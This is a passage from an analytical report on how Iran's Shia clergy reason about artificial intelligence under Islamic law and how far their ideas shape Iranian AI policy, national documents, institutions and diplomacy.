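The pessimists of the third model believe that technology can't be separated from the desires, sciences and management systems that produced it. They think all modern technology serves Western cultural dominance, so they see no point in sorting it into good and bad. They say Muslims should use it only where it is vital and work towards replacing it. Supporters of the fourth model agree that technology is not neutral, but they think nobody can keep it out for long, because society needs it and will find a way round any barrier. They would use filters as a short-term remedy and rely on culture in the long run.

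AI is dual-use under the first model, but the jurist still has to rule on each use. Clerics in the AI debate echo the pessimists when they describe present systems as Western and secular and hope for an Islamic replacement. But almost none now repeat the pessimists' advice to use as little Western technology as possible.

Some of the pessimists may have changed their minds, or they may hold the same views but not be published in official outlets, whereas Nasiri and colleagues asked for their views. A separate study, *A Close Encounter. Iranian Shiʻi Clergy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also found the clergy optimistic and connected this with their long record of adopting new technology to make their work more effective. But it drew on AI initiatives inside the seminaries, which probably attract enthusiasts.

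### The 300 questions

In January 2024 Hawzah News Agency announced a completed list of more than 300 questions on AI, covering fiqh, ethics and philosophy. The same report included an admission that the seminary had "not yet reached a shared understanding" of what AI is. Alikhani and colleagues quote that remark but none of the questions.

The study quotes, but does not answer, two questions that *Ofogh-e Hawzeh* printed in April 2025. The first is whether someone may use AI to attribute a false statement to another person. The second is whether, if the statement is genuine, they may use the person's likeness without consent. Ordinary fiqh deals with the first quickly, since lying is forbidden whatever the tool. The second is harder. Suppose someone uses AI to make a video of a marja reading out a ruling he actually gave. The video attributes nothing false to him, so an objector needs some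 other ground, such as a person's right over his own face or the likelihood that viewers will mistake the video for a recording.

### Teaching the Quran with AI

A complete argument from principle to verdict can be found only outside the seminary. Jafar Gholizadeh Jamal abad, Mousavipour Behshahri and Lotfi (2026), in *Analysis of jurisprudential implications on the permissibility of using artificial intelligence*, ask whether AI may teach the Quran. They work at Kharazmi University and the University of Tabriz, so their answer is an academic argument using Shia legal methods and has none of the authority of a marja's fatwa.

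They start from the premise that teaching the Quran is a collective duty, which rests on the whole community until enough people perform it. The texts that urge it prescribe no method. In a hadith whose chain of transmission they judge sound, Imam Jafar al-Sadiq tells believers to hold to the Quran and learn it. In another, a boy is to play for seven years, learn the Book for seven, and learn what is lawful and unlawful for seven. Jurists take an unqualified command to cover any reasonable way of obeying it, so software is allowed as well as pens and blackboards. Under a rule of reason, whatever a duty requires is itself a duty, so where teachers are too few, a program that fills the gap may be required as well as permitted.

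Some religious acts must be performed in person, but the three writers think someone with a duty to teach can delegate it, because Imam Husayn entrusted his own child to a teacher. They conclude that AI may teach the Quran if people supervise it and it treats the text accurately and with respect.

Jurists have disagreed about whether a teacher may charge for an act of worship. Al-Mufid allowed it but thought it better not to, Abu al-Salah al-Halabi forbade it, and Makarem Shirazi permits it today. Jafar Gholizadeh Jamal abad and colleagues argue that an AI subscription pays for data processing and technical support. They add that AI has no religious duties, so it performs no act of worship to charge for.

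One of the verses the three writers cite, 3:48, is weak evidence because it is about God teaching the Book to Jesus and commands nobody to do anything. The hadiths are much stronger. The serious difficulty is the old question of what AI is, which they answer inconsistently. In their introduction they say that AI has in some cases gone beyond a mere tool and become an active intermediary in teaching, but in their argument they treat it as a kind of pen. They say AI can choose an explanation of a verse to suit the pupil's level, which a pen cannot do. For that use the verdict has to rest on human supervision, and they do not say how close the supervision must be. They also offer no evidence that any existing system recites or explains the Quran correctly.

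### Medical cases

WikiShia's *Contemporary Jurisprudence* lists medical fiqh among the new branches of Shia law, along with the fiqh of the stock market, cryptocurrencies and AI. Mohammadian, who teaches at a university in Qaen in eastern Iran, wants jurists in medical fiqh to treat AI as an expert witness. AI would establish the facts of a case, and the jurist would still make the ruling.

His example is genetically modified food, which opponents say affects people's genes or causes cancer. A jurist has grounds to forbid it if eating it does serious harm. Otherwise it stays permitted, as food generally is. The jurist cannot find out from the Quran or hadith whether modified maize causes cancer, so AI would sift the medical evidence, and the ruling would follow from what it found. Mohammadian sees the same pattern in the dispute over cryptocurrencies, where he thinks jurists reach opposite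 rulings mainly because they have different ideas of what a cryptocurrency is.

Sex reassignment fits the pattern less well. Mohammadian reads several jurists, including Khomeini, as allowing it when a person really belongs to the opposite sex and the change is possible. He proposes using AI to combine medical, psychological, social and legal research to help the jurist decide whether a case meets the condition. But AI can look for evidence that a person "really belongs" to the opposite sex only after a jurist has defined what that means, and more studies won't supply the definition.

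Under the strict, newer Iranian abortion law that Mohammadian describes, a council of doctors, jurists and a judge drafts the rules for ending a pregnancy when the fetus has a serious abnormality, and at least two jurists must agree. He suggests that AI could collect data on such abnormalities and on mothers' health, and simulate the results of different decisions. He does not test a system on any of these cases. He warns that everything depends on accurate data, which matters here because a jurist who relies on an expert for the facts is poorly placed to catch the expert's mistakes.

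### Who answers for harm

If AI has no will, it is hard to see how it could be blamed for harm, so the law has to hold a person responsible. *Assessment of Criminal Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Situations*, by specialists in criminal law and criminology, considers autonomous systems that hurt someone in self-defence or an emergency. It proposes dividing responsibility among the designer, the user who supervises the system, and the regulator, with a fund to compensate victims. It criticises "legislative paralysis" in Iran but suggests that judges could start with the existing rules on indirect causation.

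Those rules have a long history in fiqh. In the classic example, a man who digs a pit in a public road owes compensation to anyone who falls in, though he never touched them. The designer of a harmful system is in a similar position, except that a learning system, unlike a pit, changes after its maker has finished with it. *An Academic Perspective on the Legal Capacity of Artificial Intelligence*, by MohammedAli and Al-Jazaeri in Qom, examines the related question of AI's own legal capacity in countries that base their laws on Sharia.

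### Engaging with AI as a duty

Some clerics speak of duty as well as permission. In December 2024 *Ofogh-e Hawzeh* carried the claim that religious scholars have a collective duty to identify and analyse the main issues in AI, a duty that lapses for the rest once enough scholars have done the work. Four months later, the headline over the two questions on false attribution and likeness was stronger: "Using artificial intelligence is not only permissible but also obligatory".

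In May 2023, the same weekly published a scriptural case for using AI. The article argued that the Quran repeatedly calls on believers to equip themselves and take up new tools. The best-known verse of this kind is 8:60, which tells them to prepare whatever force they can against their enemies. The article also described a cultural war against Islam by opponents who use the latest technology, and concluded that Muslims must arm themselves with modern weapons.

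This argument applies to persuasion the reasoning that the scholars in the 2016 interviews used to conclude that military technology is obligatory. It relies on the rule that whatever a duty requires is itself a duty, which covers only what is necessary to fulfill the duty. Clerics who want to defend Islam against AI-made propaganda may well need AI to do it, but a preacher who uses it to polish a sermon is saving time, which is permitted in fiqh but not required.

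### The quarrel with UNESCO

On 23 November 2021 UNESCO adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which asks member states to apply a common set of values and principles. The Qom seminary translated the document and wrote a critique, which it published with its Contemporary Fiqh Office. In December 2024 Hawzah News Agency presented the critique as proof that the seminary was taking the initiative on AI. The passages that Alikhani and colleagues quote from the agency's report praise the work but do not list the critique's objections. They include a remark that "our architecture", with its own philosophical foundations and ethical principles, sets the speaker's side apart in AI.

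Mohseni, a scholar in Qom, concentrates on those foundations in his critique, *An Inquiry into the UNESCO's Moral Document of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He compares the values behind the recommendation with the moral philosophy of Mohammad-Taqi Misbah Yazdi, a conservative cleric who led the Qom institute where Mohseni earned his doctorate. Mohseni's political complaint is that international organisations use such documents to bring other societies' laws and values into line with their own.

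The philosophical difference is about where moral worth comes from. UNESCO starts from human rights and human dignity. Misbah Yazdi taught that an act is good if it brings the person who does it closer to God. People who hold either view can agree on many rules for AI, including a ban on using it to deceive. They are likely to disagree about freedom of expression and equality between the sexes, where human-rights law protects choices that Iran's jurists restrict.

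## How clerical ideas reach Iranian AI policy

A seminary critique of UNESCO has no binding force until a state body acts on it. Clerics could influence Iranian AI policy through the supreme leader's directives, seats on state councils, tasks that official documents give the seminaries, and academic work that gives religious grounds for policy. Outsiders can trace this influence from a speech to a policy text only in the case of the leader's directives.

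### Khamenei's top-ten target

On 17 November 2021 Ali Khamenei told a group of young scientists that Iran could close its scientific gap with the rest of the world and create a new Islamic civilisation, according to the account published by the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution (2021). *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a report by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, says he also called AI "an important and futuristic issue" that would help to run the world, and urged Iran to become one of the top ten countries in the field.

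Officials then studied the AI strategies of 23 countries and wrote a roadmap for reaching the top ten by 2032. It called for $8 billion of investment, 600,000 trained experts and a 12 percent share of GDP for AI. The National AI Document of 2024 repeats the top-ten aim, so Khamenei clearly influenced the target. But the target is not necessarily a clerical idea, since it does not depend on fiqh and a secular president could have set the same one.

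Khamenei returned to the subject on 27 August 2024, when he met President Masoud Pezeshkian's new cabinet. Iran News' *Leader Urges Iran’s Breakthrough in AI Technologies* reports that he asked for Iran to develop its own versions of AI's infrastructure layers. His reason, according to a translation by the American media-monitoring group MEMRI (*Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei*, 2024), was that the world might one day set up an AI regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and countries that merely used AI would then have to ask permission. This argument draws on Iran's experience with nuclear inspectors and, again, not on religion.

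At the same meeting Khamenei regretted that the work begun under the previous president, Ebrahim Raisi, was unfinished. He advised that the new National AI Organization should continue it under the president's direct supervision. The cabinet shelved the organisation less than nine months later, so although Khamenei could set a national goal, his advice did not settle which office would pursue it.

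### The "satanic" fatwa

Arab News' *Iran clerics to embrace AI to help with religious activities* (2023), in contrast, reports that Khamenei issued a fatwa against AI in April 2023, calling it "satanic", and later reversed his position. The article does not include the text of the fatwa or cite a source for it.

A secret fatwa on AI would be of little use, since followers have to know a ruling to obey it. Khamenei had urged Iran to join the top ten countries in AI seventeen months before the supposed fatwa, so he would have had to reverse himself twice by September 2023. In May 2023, a month after he had supposedly condemned AI, the seminary's weekly *Ofogh-e Hawzeh* published a scriptural case for using it. An outlet so close to the establishment is very unlikely to have done that without mentioning his ruling. The claim deserves no weight unless someone produces the text.

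### His successor

Mojtaba Khamenei has spoken about AI mainly as a matter of defence. The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (9 October 2026) described his appeal as part of a push to bring AI into defence systems, which sped up after Iran's confrontation with Israel in 2024. The United States has used AI in its attacks on Iran since the war began in February 2026, which could explain his emphasis on defence.

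Mojtaba Khamenei's words may carry less force than his father's did. A June 2026 AFP story, republished by Space War as *Mojtaba Khamenei*, counted about a dozen written messages from him and no public appearances. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported in July that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was leading decision-making and that his power was unclear.

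### The National AI Document

The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution approved the outline of the National AI Document in June 2024. It had delegated the work to a smaller body, which passed the full text. The council sent the text out for execution on 20 July.

The heavily religious preamble presents AI as a means to a "new Islamic civilisation" and calls for every aspect of the technology to rest on the values of the Islamic Republic. It also lists fiqh as a dimension of AI, alongside philosophy, ethics, law and engineering. Article 1 defines AI ethics as moral principles for developing AI and using it responsibly, "based on Islamic values". Its examples include conformity to the norms of Islamic society, but the others could appear in a UNESCO list: privacy, fairness, explainability, transparency, accountability and freedom from discrimination.

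Article 2 sets out eleven principles, and the first three are openly religious. They require AI policy to respect Islamic belief and morals and to avoid whatever leads to corruption or heedlessness of God. Policy must also take account of human nature as Islamic philosophy understands it and serve the ideals of an Islamic society. The other eight principles cover matters such as self-reliance, national security, privacy, breaking the monopoly of the great powers, and preventing people from using AI to dominate others.

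Religion recedes further in Article 3, which contains the aims. Iran is to be among the ten leading countries by the Iranian year 1412 (March 2033 to March 2034). Seven goals follow:

- skilled and "committed" specialists
- infrastructure, including home-grown large models
- research that makes Iran a hub for south-west Asia
- innovation in farming, industry and services
- economic competitiveness
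- cooperation abroad, with aligned countries first
- better government, with stress on social justice, national security and cohesion

The introduction to the list of goals mentions "Islamic-Iranian" progress, and the goal on cooperation mentions the Islamic world. No goal requires anyone to check whether an AI system meets a religious standard, whereas an official could at least try to measure competitiveness or research output.

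The council addressed the document to 17 bodies, including the seminaries' management centre, the cabinet, the armed forces' general staff and the intelligence ministry. Being on the list makes the centre responsible for carrying out the policy in some way. The preamble and first three articles give no body a specific duty, so the centre's lack of one there is no sign that the state meant to leave the seminaries out.

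The religious wording doesn't have to come from Qom. The document bases its values on the constitution, the country's scientific master plan and Khamenei's statement on the "second phase" of the revolution. Its articles on values and aims cite no fatwa or seminary study. In an *Iran Daily* interview, *Iran targets top five global AI ranking* (Somali, 2024), Mohammad Reza Hasani Ahangar of the national steering council on AI described a plan for similar wording. He expected a comprehensive AI document to take its ethics chapters from Islamic principles and the thought of the revolution's leaders. Hasani Ahangar was president of Imam Hossein University, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guards. Officials like him have used this vocabulary for decades and can write it without a jurist's help.

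### Clerics on the councils

Clerics sit on the bodies that decide AI policy. The head of the judiciary, who must be a mujtahid under the constitution, automatically has a seat on the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution. Raisi, a cleric, chaired the council as president, and in December 2023 he ordered the creation of a steering committee and a national centre for AI.

According to Recorded Future, a council that screens for ideology reviewed the National AI Organization's statutes and 18,000 supporting documents before approving the organisation, to make sure they were not "tainted by Western influence". Clerics voice a very similar concern about Western technology. Nobody has published what the reviewers rejected, so it is impossible to tell whether the screening changed anything.

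The council's specialised commission on AI, set up in September 2022, seems even less likely to bring in ideas from Qom. Recorded Future lists officials from the armed forces, the supreme leader's office, the intelligence ministry and the ministry of higher education among its members, but no seminary representative. After Raisi's death, the most visible posts went to engineers. Pezeshkian made Hossein Afshin, a professor of mechanical engineering, his vice president for science, and made Mohammad Reza Aref, who studied electrical engineering at Stanford, chair of the National AI Organization.

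Internet policy falls under a second high council, the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which Ali Khamenei created in 2012. Its executive arm, the National Centre for Cyberspace, prepared its own AI document with the communications ministry, which Hasani Ahangar described in June 2024 as one of several competing drafts. The Cultural Revolution council's text prevailed, and the cyberspace centre became one of the 17 bodies it was addressed to. Hasani Ahangar thought the country's main problem was that nobody had worked out which institution should do what.

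### From organisation to law

The next two years proved him right. The National AI Organization opened in July 2024. According to Filterwatch's *Control Over Innovation* (2025), the government replaced it on 13 May 2025 with a "headquarters" under the vice president for science. Four days later, parliament approved the outline of a bill to restore the organisation. Filterwatch, which monitors internet control in Iran, attributes these reversals to deep power struggles.

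By October 2025 the name had changed again. Sultanli (2025), in *Iran Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Center*, reported that parliament had approved a bill for a national centre under the president, who would appoint its head. A secretariat would coordinate government bodies and oversee the national strategy. On 13 September 2026 the state channel Al-Alam reported that parliament speaker Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf had sent Pezeshkian a national AI development law to implement. This probably concludes the same legislative effort.

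As of late 2026, Iran has both a national AI document and an AI law, though it has had little time to carry out the law. Before the law passed, politicians argued over whether an organisation under the president or a headquarters under a vice president should run AI. They never disputed that AI should be Islamic, which may be why the religious wording passed so easily.

### Scholarship that starts from speeches

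Academic writers might be expected to carry arguments from fiqh into policy. One example is *A Jurisprudential–Legal Systematization of Artificial Intelligence in Confronting Cultural Threats* (2026), by Tabatabaee and Latifzadeh, specialists in Islamic law and private law at universities in Mashhad and Kerman. Imam Hossein University published the article.

Tabatabaee and Latifzadeh begin by coding Ali Khamenei's speeches for threats to Iranian culture and find eight, including Western influence, the weakening of the family and the distortion of history. They then look for rules of fiqh that answer these threats. Things are permitted unless religious law forbids them, so AI is permitted by default, though its status in a given case depends on its purpose. Larger principles limit how the state may use it, among them the duty to preserve the Islamic system, the rule against causing harm, and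 *nafy al-sabil*, which denies non-Muslims domination over Muslims. They conclude that the "Islamization" of AI is possible and a religious necessity.

The argument is weakest at that last step. A presumption that AI is permitted doesn't establish that a particular kind of AI is obligatory. They base the obligation on verses about judging by what God has revealed and about God settling people on the earth to cultivate it, but these would apply equally to roads and banks. They also cite a hadith that a man follows the religion of his friend, and extend it from friends to tools. *Nafy al-sabil* would have been a better foundation, because dependence on a foreign supplier can give that supplier power.

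The quotations in their table of threats are about broadcasting, culture and national identity, and none mentions AI. The policy grounds therefore come from the leader's older warnings about the media, with fiqh added afterwards. *Review of the Islamic Republic of Iran's strategies for developing artificial intelligence* (Faiz Afra, 2025) likewise draws a strategy for AI infrastructure from Khamenei's statements. Faiz Afra, vice president for culture at Islamic Azad University, compares AI's future role in national independence to that of nuclear energy. Zarifian Yeganeh's *Value Based Artificial Intelligence Governance Model in Iran* builds on the National AI Document itself.

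All three articles start from a state text or a leader's speech, so they document the state's influence on the scholars. Officials may find such articles useful for defending a policy, but the articles can't have caused a decision that was made before they were written.

### The case for values-based AI

Clerics themselves make a simpler case for what can be called values-based AI, meaning AI built on Islamic data, principles and aims. Alikhani and colleagues found clerics who believe that whoever supplies a model's data can steer it. Most of that data comes from societies with other values, and many good Islamic datasets are closed to developers. The clerics therefore argue that Iran needs its own data, algorithms and computers. Mohammad Ghotbi, the Qom technology official who promised faster fatwas, made a milder version of the argument in 2023, when Arab News quoted him as saying that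 his organisation was localising technology "because our cultural values differ".

The premise about data is sound, since Hasan Latifi's trial of ChatGPT found a Sunni slant that a Shia believer could reasonably object to. But it doesn't follow that Iran must build everything itself, because better data might correct much of the slant in a model someone else has trained. Local adaptation also doesn't guarantee better religious answers. In the FarsEval test, two models adapted to Persian did worse on religious questions than Llama3-70B, a much larger general model.

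Ali Khamenei's fear of having to ask for foreign permission is a stronger argument for domestic computing than the worry about values, because a foreign supplier can cut off even a service that answers questions about prayer well. Clerics and officials tend to combine the two arguments, so they end up using a worry about values, which data might relieve fairly cheaply, to support a very expensive programme of national self-sufficiency.

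Iran's choice of partners also fits poorly with the argument from values. Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that Iran became a founding member of the body, which China had proposed, in July 2026. If American models carry American values, Chinese models should carry Chinese ones. Tabatabaee and Latifzadeh instead cite China as proof that a state can fit AI to its own culture. China's example is reasonable evidence that such control is possible, but China had far more money and hardware than Iran.

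### Money and machines

In April 2025 Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put investment in AI and related infrastructure at about $20 billion in Saudi Arabia, $1.4 billion in the United Arab Emirates, and less than $50 million in Iran, according to Filterwatch. Other estimates for Iran reach about $100 million, and Recorded Future calls the record opaque. Even the higher figure is little more than one percent of the $8 billion in the roadmap. The head of an Iranian technology company, Zaeem, called the National AI Document "more aspirational than realistic" because it did not specify resources.

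Researchers at Imam Hossein University reached a similar view from inside the system. They interviewed 20 people from government, universities and industry about the years 2015 to 2025 for *Elucidating the Role of Governance*. They concluded that Iran had done well at producing knowledge and winning acceptance for AI, but was badly short of hardware and skilled people. Clerics are best placed to supply acceptance, which by this account Iran already has, and a fatwa in favour of domestic chips would not provide the missing hardware.

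Hasani Ahangar said in 2024 that Iran ranked between 15th and 17th in the world for scientific output in AI, 75th for technology and 95th for practical use, but he spoke of reaching the top five. Iran has since opened a pilot data centre with graphics processors at a technology park near Tehran and begun a project to make its own AI chips. Filterwatch notes, however, that the country's ageing power grid would struggle to support large-scale training.

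### Surveillance and the courts

On 16 September 2026, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV published *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’*. The National AI Document similarly contains a principle against using AI to dominate people. Outside researchers think the Iranian state is itself using AI this way.

Recorded Future judges it "very likely" that Iran has increased its efforts to use AI to enforce morality rules and monitor opponents, especially since the protests that began in 2022. This is an intelligence estimate, and the company acknowledges that the available sources rarely show which models officials use or how they use them. Filterwatch agrees but cites Recorded Future, so it isn't independent confirmation. Filterwatch also warns that useful services can get people used to handing over data, such as an AI assistant for Arbaeen, the annual Shia pilgrimage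 to Karbala.

Religion affects the state's use of AI most directly in morality enforcement. A camera system that detects uncovered hair applies a religious rule. But the state imposed that rule decades ago and would have wanted to enforce it whatever clerics in Qom decided about the nature of AI.

Filterwatch's evidence on the courts is more specific. The judiciary's Tenad system uses more than 110 million court decisions to help judges find conflicting rulings. Filterwatch argues that a system trained on unfair decisions will repeat their unfairness and press judges to conform. The risk is real, though Filterwatch has not tested Tenad's results. The judiciary's reform plan also aims to "eliminate human intervention" in referring cases to experts. Choosing an expert is very different from deciding a case, so the plan does not directly contradict the many writers in Qom who want AI to assist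 a human jurist. Article 167 of the constitution sets a firmer limit. It requires judges to turn to Islamic sources and valid fatwas when no law covers a case, which is close to the work that clerics in Qom are still debating whether to automate.

### What Iran told the United Nations

In 2025 Iran gave the United Nations its views on military AI, in reply to a General Assembly resolution that asked about uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. The submission opens "In the Name of God", but its six numbered points contain no religious argument. If clerical ideas guided Iranian AI policy, they ought to appear when Iran explains that policy abroad.

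Iran asked that states keep the authority to regulate AI, that the UN work by consensus, and that the digital divide not become an "AI divide". It supported "exclusively peaceful" uses, but accepted that armed forces could also benefit from them. It preferred legally binding agreements to voluntary norms, but thought it too early to say that existing international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applied in full. A year earlier, Khamenei had warned of an international regulator. His warning is compatible with Iran's position, because under consensus Iran could block any regulator it disliked.

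Iran also objected to the phrase "responsible application" as too abstract and open to political misuse, and proposed "peaceful application" instead. Yet its own National AI Document defines AI ethics partly as guidance for responsible use. In Iran, Islamic values define what "responsible" means, whereas at the UN other governments would have a say in its meaning.

A diplomat writing for 193 states has good reason to leave out fiqh, so its absence from the submission is weaker evidence than it might seem. But Iran has used religious rulings in arms diplomacy before. In 2005 its representatives cited Ali Khamenei's fatwa against nuclear weapons at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The submission on military AI cites no comparable ruling, either because none existed or because Iran chose not to use one. The submission and the domestic document share a concern for sovereignty, security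 and freedom from the great powers, all of which Iran can defend without religious argument.
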